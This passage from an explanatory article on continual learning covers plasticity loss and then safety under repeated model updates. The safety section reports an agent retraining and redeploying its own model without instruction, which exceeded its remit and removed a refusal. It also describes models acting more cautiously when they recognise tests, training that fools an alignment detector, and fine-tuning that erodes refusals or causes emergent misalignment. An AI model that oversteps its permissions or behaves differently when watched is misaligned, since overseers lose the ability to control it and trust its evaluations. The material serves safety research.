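Replay protects an ability only if the stored examples use it or something related to it. It can even increase the damage to an ability they leave out. For example, the linear model can be given a third weight, so that it starts at (1, 0, 0), and a second old example, with input (0, 0.6, 0.8) and answer 0, that is not stored. Training on the new input, now (0.6, 0.8, 0), without replay changes the model's answer for the second old example from 0 to −0.29. Replaying the other old example, (1, 0, 0), during training leads to the weights (1, −0.75, 0), which change that answer to −0.45 instead.

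Again, the model has enough capacity, because the weights (1, −0.75, 0.5625) fit all three examples. But nothing in the new data or the stored data would lead training to change the third weight.

Sampling old data at random avoids having to guess which abilities matter, but it covers rare ones thinly. The 5% replay in the earlier cost comparison draws about 190 billion tokens a year from a collection of 10 trillion, or about 1.9%. If 10,000 tokens of the old text are in some rare dialect, the model will see about 190 of them in a year. Related text may make up for some of this, just as unrelated prompts helped distillation restore Qwen3-8B's ability to follow instructions, but it is hard to predict how far this protection extends.

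Some abilities have no obvious examples to store. A language model may be good at noticing that a question rests on a false assumption, or at keeping a story consistent over many pages, even though its developer never collected data for either. It may also have learned to refuse dangerous requests, which rarely appear in ordinary new data. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that a large model's earlier tasks are so numerous, perhaps unlimited, that nobody can measure forgetting on all of them.

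Tests have the same gap as replay, especially if the developer uses one list of abilities for both. A random sample does not solve this, because if an ability matters in one request in 100,000, a random test of 10,000 requests has about a 90% chance of containing none of those requests.

Average accuracy can hide losses even when the tests cover them. If an update fixes 60 cases out of 1,000 and breaks 50 others, accuracy rises by one percentage point. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updates to self-driving software, therefore compares each new version with the starting checkpoint and counts the cases that got worse. None of the three earlier driving benchmarks it was compared with did this.

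A developer can look for unexpected losses of ability by running an old checkpoint alongside the new one on a sample of live requests and examining the answers that differ. The developer doesn't need a list of abilities to test, and people have to label only the answers that differ. But the comparison covers only the requests that users are making at the time. In July, the bank could compare its two fraud models on every payment and still not discover that the new one had become worse at judging Christmas payments.

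## Losing the ability to learn after many updates

A model can stay accurate on what it learned earlier and still become harder to update. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, where plasticity is a network's ability to learn something new with a given amount of data and computation. Suppose the imaginary bank collects 1,000 labelled examples of each new kind of fraud. In the first year, training on them cuts the model's error on that fraud to 5%. In the fifth year, the same number of equally difficult examples cuts it only to 12%. The model may still classify older payments as accurately as before, so a test for forgetting would not detect the problem. Replay helps the model retain old answers but doesn't protect its ability to learn new ones, and the regret bounds assume a learner that can always adapt.

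### Thousands of image tasks

Psychologists noticed this effect in small networks around 2000. The standard demonstration with modern methods is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, which Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They paired up 1,000 classes of photographs, so that one task might be to tell cats from houses and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each task, they trained a network on 1,200 small images for 250 passes, or 3,000 gradient steps, and then tested it on 200 new images. The network kept its weights between tasks, except for the output layer, which they reset. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well.

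The deep network's accuracy reached 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it had fallen close to or below a linear network's, whatever the step size. A linear network has no hidden layers and can only add up weighted pixel values, so by then the deep network was getting almost no benefit from its extra layers.

Another of their experiments resembles updating with unlimited replay. A network learned to recognise five more classes at a time, up to 100, while still training on all the earlier ones. Up to 40 classes, it was more accurate than a new network trained from scratch on the same images, but by 100 classes it was 5% less accurate. A developer who stopped the experiment at 40 classes would have concluded that updating was the better method.

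The length of the test also mattered in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant-like robot improved for about 3 million steps, where researchers usually stop, and then its performance collapsed even though its surroundings had not changed. Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse to both forgetting and lost plasticity, since the robot forgot a good way of walking and then could not relearn it.

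### What changes inside the network

Some units stop working. Many networks use units that output max(0, w·x + b), where x is the unit's input, w its incoming weights and b a constant. If w·x + b is negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. A small change to w or b then has no effect on the loss, so the gradient is zero and training can't reactivate the unit. When Dohare and colleagues trained a network on 800 versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels scrambled differently, up to 25% of its units got stuck at zero.

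The weights also grow, which tends to make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others. A step size small enough for the steep directions makes slow progress in the rest.

Finally, the units become more alike. The effective rank of a layer measures how many distinct patterns its outputs contain. If p_k is the share of the total strength that belongs to pattern k, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k)

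A layer with four equally strong patterns has an effective rank of 4. If one pattern has 97% of the strength and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, and the layer provides little for new learning to build on.

These signs explain only part of the problem. Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off units during training, made the loss of plasticity worse without much effect on any of these signs. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, made it much worse.

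### Resetting the least useful units

A new network starts with small, varied random weights, and training gradually removes that variety. Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, keeps adding some back. At each update, the algorithm does the following:

1. It takes an ordinary gradient step.
2. It updates a usefulness score for every hidden unit: u_new = 0.99 · u_old + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w_out|, where h is the unit's output and w_out are its weights to the next layer.
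3. It resets a very small share of the units, choosing those with the lowest scores among the units above a minimum age.
4. It gives each reset unit random incoming weights, outgoing weights of zero, and a score and age of zero.

Suppose one unit has an output of 2 and outgoing weights that add up to 0.5, while another has an output of 3 and outgoing weights that add up to 0.01. Their contributions are 1 and 0.03, so the algorithm would reset the second unit, which hardly affects the network's answers. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so at first it has no effect on the answers and gets the lowest possible score. Without the minimum age, the algorithm would reset it again at once. In the experiment with 100 classes, the algorithm could not reset a unit during its first 1,000 updates, and it reset about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

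In that experiment, continual backpropagation eliminated the disadvantage relative to retraining. It also stayed accurate over 5,000 of the paired-image tasks. On the last task, it reached its best accuracy after ten passes through the images, compared with about 125 for a completely reset network, so training on earlier tasks was still helping it learn faster.

However, the scores reflect only recent data. After 500 updates, a unit's earlier contributions have less than 1% of their original weight. If the bank's model used some units only for Christmas shopping, the algorithm could reset them in July. A method that preserves plasticity can therefore cause forgetting, which Dohare and colleagues acknowledge their method does not address.

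### Weight decay, noise and gradual change

Weight decay is a simpler method that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which stops the weights from growing. It kept accuracy improving over 5,000 paired-image tasks, but on the scrambled digits it only slowed the decline, because units kept dying. With the simulated robots, it prevented a collapse only when it was so strong that the robots never learned to move very well.

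Shrink and Perturb also adds a little random noise to the weights, which can revive dead units. It almost eliminated the problem on the scrambled digits, but too much noise made matters worse and too little had no effect.

The best remedy also depends on the network. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) found that weight decay preserved the ability to learn in an 18-layer image network but did not help a simpler one. Shrink and Perturb worked well on artificial language tasks but unreliably on images. ReDo, another method of resetting inactive units, helped somewhat with images but not much with language. A likely reason is that Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, usually have smooth units that rarely become completely inactive. The success of unit resets in image networks is therefore weak evidence that they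 would work in a language model.

Liu and Mou also argue that most experiments exaggerate the problem by switching tasks abruptly. They trained a small network on pictures of digits with random labels and repeatedly changed the labels. With abrupt changes, its accuracy on the training pictures fell from 100% to the level of guessing within 50 tasks. When each change happened in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed nearly perfect.

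A developer can imitate gradual change by mixing old and new examples and slowly raising the share of new ones. After a concept shift, though, the old examples have the wrong labels, so including them would delay the correction. Gradual change also does not always prevent loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues found it in very small networks on a task whose inputs changed slowly.

### Old weights or a fresh start

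Even without any distribution shift, earlier training can harm later learning. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained an image network on a random half of a dataset and then on all of it (a warm start). Its accuracy on new images was 51.7%, compared with 56.2% for a network trained on all the data from scratch. With the Adam optimizer, the accuracies were 74.4% and 78.0%. Both networks fitted their training data perfectly, so training accuracy did not reveal the difference. Logistic regression, which has a convex loss, lost very little accuracy from a warm start.

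The damage appeared after only a few passes through the first half of the data. When the data arrived 1,000 images at a time, the gap grew with each batch. Some combinations of step size and batch size closed the gap, but training then took about as long as starting from scratch, and the final weights had little in common with the earlier ones.

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes a second form of plasticity loss, in which a network can fit new data but generalises poorly from them. It finds that raising the effective learning rate again can restore some of the lost plasticity. Whether the two forms have the same cause is still unclear.

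Ash and Adams developed Shrink and Perturb for this problem. Before each round of training, they multiplied every weight by a number λ between 0 and 1, then added noise. With λ = 0.6, the network was as accurate as one trained from scratch and took much less time to train.

Their explanation is that a trained network is already confident about the old examples, so they produce tiny gradients while new examples produce large ones. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident without changing most of its answers. In a simple three-layer network, multiplying each layer's weights by λ = 0.6 multiplies the log-odds by 0.6³, or 0.216. The probability of a correct answer with log-odds of 6 then falls from 99.8% to 79%. The gradient of the loss with respect to the log-odds becomes almost 90 times as large, so the old example influences training again.

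A warm start often helps when new data are scarce, as in ordinary fine-tuning. When new data are plentiful, training from scratch can be better, but Ash and Adams could not predict at what point it becomes better. They also trained their networks on all the data at every round, so Shrink and Perturb saves time but still requires keeping the old data.

A developer who has kept the data may be able to retrain from scratch occasionally. In the earlier comparison, daily updates with 5% old data took 3.8 trillion tokens a year. Retraining from scratch once at the end of the year would add about 13.7 trillion, bringing the total to about 17.5 trillion, roughly an eighth of what monthly retraining would take.

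### Tests on language models

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*. They trained language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. Each model trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language, for up to 48 cycles with fresh text in each. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was never part of the main training, measured how quickly the copy's loss fell, and then discarded the copy.

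Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, but a model with 83 million weights did so only after the seventh. Larger models also gained more at first from having learned other languages. The decline itself was fairly small, and the researchers had to smooth their measurements to locate its start. They estimated that it begins after

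T = 0.000013 · P^0.8269

language tasks, where P is the number of weights. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by about 77%. For a model with 1 billion weights, the formula predicts a start after 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and for one with 7 billion weights, after about 9 trillion tokens. These are long extrapolations from a fit with visible outliers.

A model may still be able to learn after a decline starts. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, well past the point where a decline was predicted to start, and developers have fine-tuned it widely.

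Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on all eight languages mixed together. The one with 27 million weights fell below its initial performance after 475 billion tokens of mixed languages, compared with 320 billion when it trained on them one after another. Ordinary pretraining can therefore reduce a model's plasticity before deployment.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found signs of this loss in a larger model. They fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion weights, to follow instructions. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before fine-tuning. In the same comparison, models with 7 billion weights showed no such effect up to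 3 trillion tokens.

Springer and colleagues attribute the problem to models becoming more sensitive to weight changes. In their smaller test models, a weight change of a given size did more damage the longer pretraining had lasted. Part of the problem is therefore that updates make the model forget what it had already learned. Smaller updates can limit this damage, but they also limit what the model can learn.

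Other results are more encouraging. In *Evaluating Temporal Plasticity in Foundation Time Series Models for Incremental Fine-tuning*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) updated forecasting models on ten successive periods of flight and bike-sharing data. Large pretrained models stayed much closer to the accuracy of full retraining than small models. When the pandemic changed flight patterns, one small model's error reached about ten times that of full retraining.

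A complete reset also looks less attractive for language models than for image networks. In *FIRE* (2026), a small GPT model adapted less well to new text the longer it had initially been trained. Resetting all its weights did not improve the result, because the model lost too much useful knowledge.

Developers may be able to prevent some of the loss of learning ability during pretraining. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay and then fine-tuned them. Weight decay above the usual 0.1 gave better results after fine-tuning. For one model with a long pretraining run, 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning, so a developer choosing by pretraining loss alone would have picked the less adaptable model. However, the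 models went through only one round of fine-tuning, not a long series of updates.

### How far the evidence reaches

None of these experiments shows a loss of plasticity over a long series of updates in a language model with billions of weights. The largest model tested on a long series had 314 million weights, and the evidence at 1 billion weights comes from a single pretraining run. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that an earlier study of models with more than a billion weights used only eight tasks, which may be too few to reveal the effect.

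Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, measured forgetting and learning over sequences of 5 to 15 tasks. Less forgetting consistently went with smaller gains from new tasks when they measured the models' internal representations, but they found no consistent relationship in the models' answers.

A product updated every five hours, like Cursor's, goes through about 1,750 versions a year, but a new version is not equivalent to a new task. The 2,000 paired-image tasks took 6 million gradient steps. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* used 16 steps in each round, and a model updated with that many every night would need about 1,000 years to reach 6 million. Steps in such different networks are not directly comparable, but light updates may reduce a model's ability to learn very slowly.

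A developer can check for this with a version of the Vietnamese test. The developer would set aside a task that never enters the main training, regularly train a copy of the current model on it, and compare the results with those of earlier checkpoints. Measurements of the network's internal state can't yet replace this test. In the language experiments, the model with 12 million weights lost the most plasticity. Its share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle, but its learning kept getting worse.

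## Safety training and safety tests in a model that keeps changing

After pretraining, developers usually train language models to refuse dangerous requests and answer honestly. The results of this safety training are stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities, so an update can weaken them like any other ability that the new data leave out. If the imaginary bank's fraud model gets worse at judging Christmas payments, the mistakes will show up in December, but a chatbot's developer may not find out that the chatbot has stopped refusing dangerous requests until someone makes one.

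### Harmless data can weaken refusals

In the classic study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, which are ordinary collections of instructions and helpful answers. They gave the models 330 requests that the developers' usage policies prohibited, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers with the worst rating before and after one pass through the fine-tuning data.

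| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Larger step sizes and smaller batches generally did more damage. Some safeguards, including those against malware and fraud, weakened more than others. Mixing refusal examples into the Alpaca data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 21.8% with 250 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, still four times the original figure. These models are old, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to current models.

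*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations. Safety training may mainly change the first few words of an answer, or its effects may depend on a small share of the weights. Models may also tend to revert to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, which involved far more data.

The first explanation also suggests why the damage can go unnoticed. A refusal typically begins with words like "I can't", while the answers in instruction data begin with the help requested. Suppose a model's log-odds of starting its answer to a dangerous request with a refusal are 5, and each update lowers them by 1.

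| Updates | Log-odds of refusing | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 2 | 3 | 95.3% |
| 3 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 5 | 0 | 50.0% |

The first update lowers the refusal rate by about one percentage point and the fifth lowers it by 23, although both reduce the log-odds of refusal by the same amount. A developer who tracks only the refusal rate sees little change at first, while the model loses much of its safety margin. Tracking the log-odds would reveal the loss earlier.

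### Narrow data and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can cause broader misbehavior as well as weaken refusals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write code with security vulnerabilities and found that it also misbehaved on tasks unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from a loss of refusals. A model that has lost its refusals complies with harmful requests, while an emergently misaligned model may give harmful answers to a wide range of other prompts.

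Researchers have since reproduced the effect in several model families and sizes, even with adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned on narrow data about medicine, finance or sport. Each model gave eight answers to each of 168 prompts outside its training subject. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% for the medical model, 34.5% for the financial model and 27.3% for the sports model.

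Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that training on insecure code erodes the model's earlier alignment. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that different data lead to different misbehaviour, which erosion alone does not easily explain. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice recommend harmful things.

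The finding means that systematic labelling errors in one area might affect an online-updated model's behaviour elsewhere. For example, a coding assistant that trains on the code its users keep may learn from code with undiscovered security flaws. However, the researchers built their datasets to contain a particular fault, whereas most of the code users keep is presumably sound. The risk is probably greater for a model that trains on a narrow stream of data, such as one customer's corrections.

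### Safety scores over a series of updates

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured how repeated updates affect safety by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on five subjects in turn, with about 5,000 examples for each. Their safety score averaged three measures: how often the model refused harmful requests, how truthful it was and how free it was of social bias.

| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
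|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety examples mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Plain fine-tuning on the first three subjects raised the average score on those subjects from 38.2 to 62.7, while the general knowledge score fell only from 46.1 to 44.8. A developer who tested only these abilities would have approved a model that had lost more than half its safety score. Changing the order of the three subjects made little difference.

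With EWC, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, the model scored 52.1 after three subjects, not much better than with plain fine-tuning. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) points out that such methods aim to preserve task performance rather than alignment. SafeAnchor instead uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in the adapter's weights that matter for safe behaviour. It then removes most of the part of each gradient step that lies along those directions, and penalises changes in the model's answers to the same examples. After each subject, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests and, if the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5%, trains it briefly on safety examples.

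Even with this protection, the model lost about two points per update. At that rate, its score would halve after about 23 updates, though the updates in the study were much larger than a typical nightly update would be. Guo and colleagues tested only two models, both with about 7 billion weights. The final score of 24.9 is also surprisingly low, since the truthfulness and bias scores would have averaged only 37 even if the model had refused nothing. Other researchers should try to reproduce the result.

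*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern within single tasks. Models gave harmful answers more often the longer they were trained, although the effect was milder for maths and code. The defences it tested delayed the decline but did not stop it. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), however, conclude in *Learning to Stay Safe* that the tradeoff between safety and usefulness is not fundamental. Their method estimates the safety risk throughout training and restricts updates accordingly. It preserved alignment in models with 3 to 8 billion weights and kept them competitive on the new tasks.

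### An update nobody ordered

A developer can protect only the updates it controls. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the AI security company Irregular in September 2026, describes a case in which an agent retrained a model on its own initiative. In the experiments, one open model powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain English into an invented query language, and at first it got every test query wrong. Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to fix the problem. The agent had access to the model's weights and training tools, but its instructions did not mention training.

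The agent fine-tuned the shared model and deployed the new version, which changed both the application and future copies of the agent. Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had training tools and the model's weights, and less likely when the application's code offered an obvious fix. They were less reliable at completing the whole update than at proposing it.

Retraining also had side effects. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reports that the updated model could reproduce three of the six invented secrets Irregular had planted in the training data. In another test, retraining removed a refusal the model had learned. Irregular created these conditions deliberately, so the results show that such updates can happen but don't show how common they are. They also suggest that permission to fix software should not automatically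 include permission to replace the model.

### The drift argument

A model could drift away from its original behaviour even if its developer tests every update and rejects those that fail, because the tests remove only the failures they detect. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal call this the alignment drift hypothesis, which holds that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if its developer selects for alignment with fixed, unreliable measures.

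A small calculation shows how selection can lead to this result. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of introducing a flaw that the tests catch and a 0.1% chance of introducing one that they miss. Over 1,000 updates, the developer rejects about ten versions and has a 63% chance of accepting at least one flaw that the tests miss. With an update every five hours, as in Cursor's cycle, the chance is 83% after a year. If nothing else removes these flaws, they accumulate while every accepted version passes the tests.

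Using the tests as a training signal can make them less reliable. Clymer and colleagues simulated a model that was rewarded in training for scoring well on an alignment detector. Each time the detector reported a problem, training made the model slightly more aligned but also made the detector slightly more likely to overstate the model's alignment. Small shifts toward misalignment could then accumulate unnoticed. The people or models that judge updates can also drift. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that revising an evaluator using outputs it previously approved may reinforce its blind spots.

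Clymer and colleagues also give reasons to doubt the hypothesis. One argument for drift is that random changes will tend to destroy alignment because it is a very specific state, but misalignment that stays hidden from every test is a specific state too. Random changes would lead from alignment to hidden misalignment only if models with hidden misalignment far outnumbered aligned ones, a path connected the two groups along which performance never dropped much, and training favoured the larger group. Clymer and colleagues knew of no experiments that had tested these claims.

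Selection can also slow drift. In another of their simulations, a population of 10,000 agents drifted at different speeds, and the developer replaced those it caught. The fast drifters disappeared first, so alignment fell only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 lowered alignment about as much as going from 10 to 100. With fewer slow drifters in the starting population, however, misalignment built up much faster.

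Clymer and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current AI agents. They point out that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which its developer did not train to be honest or harmless, still produced mostly benign reasoning. The safety scores in Guo and colleagues' experiment support the weaker claim that safeguards decay when nobody protects them. But ordinary tests revealed that decay, so the experiment is not evidence for hidden misalignment.

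### How an evaluation expires

Drift also weakens the value of tests by outside evaluators, such as government AI safety institutes. Evaluators test checkpoint M, but by the time they publish their report, users may be talking to M′ or M″. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. It then learns from its users for six months, and three things may change:

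- CodeBot learns more about attacks from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons.
- Users object to its refusals. Many of them have good reasons, so it learns to give way more often.
- It learns to recognise formal, systematic questions as tests and answers them more cautiously than ordinary ones.

None of these changes requires an attacker. The third is the hardest to deal with, because repeating the original tests would not reveal it.

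Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no test that looks only at a model's answers, even with unlimited questions, can certify that the model will remain safe when its developer updates it. This is because two models can give the same answer to every question but respond differently to training.

A tiny network shows how. It multiplies its input by a weight a and the result by a weight b, so its answer is a · b · x. One version has a = 1 and b = 1, and the other has a = 10 and b = 0.1, so both always answer x. Now train each on a single example with input 1 and correct answer 0.9, using a squared-error loss of ½(a · b · x − y)² and a step size of 0.1:

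| Version | Weights before | Answer to 1 before | Weights after | Answer to 1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Second | 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 9.999 and 0 | 0 |

The same small correction barely changes the first version but wipes out the second. Bakman and colleagues also built language models that passed standard tests of privacy, refusals or honesty but failed badly after one gradient step on harmless data. They designed the models to fail this way, so the experiment shows that such models can exist, not that ordinary training produces them. Testing each new version could reveal the problem, but a certificate for the original model would not.

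### The cost of testing every version

Testing every version may be too expensive. Stephanie Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model, updated every minute, which would create 720,000 versions a day. If a full set of safety tests cost $1,000, testing every version would cost $720 million a day. Chan also imagines half of all adults having a personal assistant that learns about their lives. Many models would then have only one user, and testing one would reveal little about another.

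In an earlier version of the talk, Chan (2025) said that alignment training by reinforcement learning was too large and expensive to repeat. That claim seems too strong, since Cursor runs a round of reinforcement learning every five hours and SafeAnchor's repair takes only 200 training steps. But a short repair restores what its examples cover, which may not be everything the original training achieved.

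Repeated testing also risks overfitting. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes the same questions, or uses the results in training, the model may improve on the tests without becoming safer. Chan suggests some checks that need fewer resources and depend less on fixed answers. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night. A developer can test this even after the laws change, without knowing the new correct answers. Chan does not expect such checks to be enough, and at the time of the talks nobody had applied them to models that keep learning.

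Freezing the model is one alternative, but it also has safety risks. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continual reinforcement learning, argues that frozen systems either get worse as the world changes or need people to intervene, and that both are risky. It also suggests that a learning system could adapt to new safety rules without complete retraining. The first argument is correct about models that stay frozen indefinitely, but it applies less to a developer who freezes each version, tests it and replaces it every few weeks.

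### A test before each release

A compromise is to let training continue in the background and deploy a new checkpoint only after it passes tests. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of questions and on a fresh set from new conditions. The fresh questions reduce overfitting, but someone has to write and label them.

Detecting rare failures takes many test requests. To show with 95% confidence that a model complies with fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous requests, a developer needs to test about 3,000 of them without a single failure. Testing 200 without a failure rules out only rates above about 1.5%. A company could run the 200-request test at every update and the 3,000-request test every week, but its users would then be exposed for up to a week to failures that only the longer test can detect.

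Tests before release may also predict later performance poorly. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) studied agents that improve themselves by saving lessons for later use, seemingly without changing their weights. When the agents chose between possible updates, validation results agreed with results on new tasks only about 56% of the time. Average performance could improve while a few agents got much worse. The same problem can affect a major product, as when OpenAI released a sycophantic update that had passed every required test.

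A model can answer the same question differently each time, which makes small changes hard to detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) proposes a control in which evaluators compare two samples from the same unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise, and an update counts as a change only if it produces a larger difference. In the paper's experiments, a single overall score would have missed a real change because the change affected only some kinds of behaviour.

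If a bad version gets through, the developer can roll back to an earlier one. This is much easier than finding and removing a harmful pattern from the weights, which nobody knows how to do reliably, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. But rollback works only if someone notices the problem, and it discards everything useful the model has learned since the earlier version. If the flaw appeared 200 updates ago, the developer has to decide whether losing those updates is worse than keeping the flaw.

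### Updating only on proven gain

Tests before release usually reject an update if it makes the model worse, but *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) requires evidence that the update makes the model better. Its system handles tasks with a fixed list of options, such as identifying what a bank's customer wants. When labelled examples from a new source arrive, the system trains a candidate model on most of them, along with some old examples. It then compares the candidate with the current model on 80 held-out examples, ignoring those that both models get right or both get wrong. A sign test calculates how likely the remaining results would be if the two models were equally good. The system accepts the candidate only if this probability is below 10% and accuracy on old examples has fallen by no more than five points.

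If a candidate corrects 12 of the 80 answers but gets six others wrong that were previously right, it gains 7.5 percentage points. If the two models were equally good, a result at least this favourable would still occur about 12% of the time, so the system rejects the update. With twice as many examples and the same proportions, it would accept the update.

Saeed and colleagues ran this procedure on four batches of data in sequence. One was a control with no shift, so an update could not be expected to help. With Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, the system rejected the control update and accepted the three useful ones in all three runs. Its final accuracy was 70.5%, compared with 66.3% to 68.1% for five other methods. Most of this advantage came from how it trained the candidates, since accuracy was still 69.3% without the gain requirement.

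The requirement was too strict for the larger Qwen3-4B. In all three runs, the system rejected an update on financial news because the gains of 2.5 to 7.5 points were not statistically significant. It scored 65.9% on that task, while the other methods scored 68.7% to 73.0%. Better models have less room to improve, so this rule requires more labels for them. Without those labels, the system may leave a model unchanged after a real shift.

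Until it is updated, a model can reduce the damage by declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Saeed and colleagues' system estimates the risk of each answer and sets a limit meant to keep errors below 10% of the answers given. Under shift, the larger model answered 60% of inputs with an average error of 6.2%, but its error rate exceeded 10% in six of 27 tests. The limit's guarantee holds only if the test data resemble the data used to set it, and an unforeseen shift breaks this condition.

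The gain requirement is also limited as a safety measure because it tests accuracy rather than safeguards. It allows each useless candidate up to a 10% chance of acceptance. It requires proof of improvement on new data but only a lack of visible decline on old data, and each batch added just 20 examples to the old-data check. A developer could add a separate safety test and require proof that any loss is below some limit, but this would take far more questions than showing a large gain in accuracy.

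### A limit on the distance from the tested model

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes allowing a model to change freely within some measured distance of the version that evaluators tested, with an automatic re-evaluation if it goes further. *RADE* provides a simple measure for two consecutive versions:

D = the probability that the two versions choose different outcomes for the same request

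The outcomes are broad types of response, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. If two versions produce different outcomes for 20 of 1,000 requests, D is 2%. The developer can then inspect those 20 requests, though a change is not necessarily bad. D does not measure changes in the content of answers. CodeBot could start writing insecure code instead of secure code without affecting D, because both count as answering.

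A model can also become unsafe while its overall D stays low. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a model that no longer refuses any of them may have a D of only 0.1%. The developer therefore has to measure D separately on dangerous requests. Because small changes add up, the developer should also limit the distance from the tested version as well as from yesterday's version.

The main difficulty is that useful learning also moves the model away from the tested version. After a concept shift, a limit on all changes would block corrections the model needs. A strict limit on changes to refusals and a looser one on changes to factual answers would be more sensible, but whether the model should refuse sometimes depends on the facts. For example, whether CodeBot should explain a vulnerability may depend on whether the software's maker has fixed it.

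Distance between weights is a poor substitute for changes in the model's outputs, although it would be easier to calculate. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it predicted forgetting much less well. The two-weight network also shows that a small step can have very different effects in models that had behaved identically.

### Separating fixed and changeable parts

Another proposal is to keep safeguards in a part of the system that updates can't change. Freezing the main model and training only an adapter is not enough. When Guo and colleagues did this, the safety score still fell to 24.9. Training an adapter of only rank 1 can also produce emergent misalignment.

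SafeAnchor separates directions in the adapter's weights instead. When it blocked all movement along the directions that mattered for safety and used no other protections, the safety score after three subjects was 79.6. The average score on the new subjects was 58.3, compared with 62.7 for plain fine-tuning. A less strict version narrowed this gap, but some useful learning apparently requires the same directions as safe behaviour. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that a long series of updates could run out of unprotected directions.

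A separate filter with its own frozen weights can check the model's answers and block harmful ones, and updating the model leaves the filter unchanged. But the filter may face its own distribution shift if the model starts to write in ways that the filter's training data did not include. Some filters use less compute by reading the model's internal representations instead of its text. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) points out that these filters rely on the representations staying nearly the same from one version of the model to the next, but an update may change them.

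### Checks on internal mechanisms

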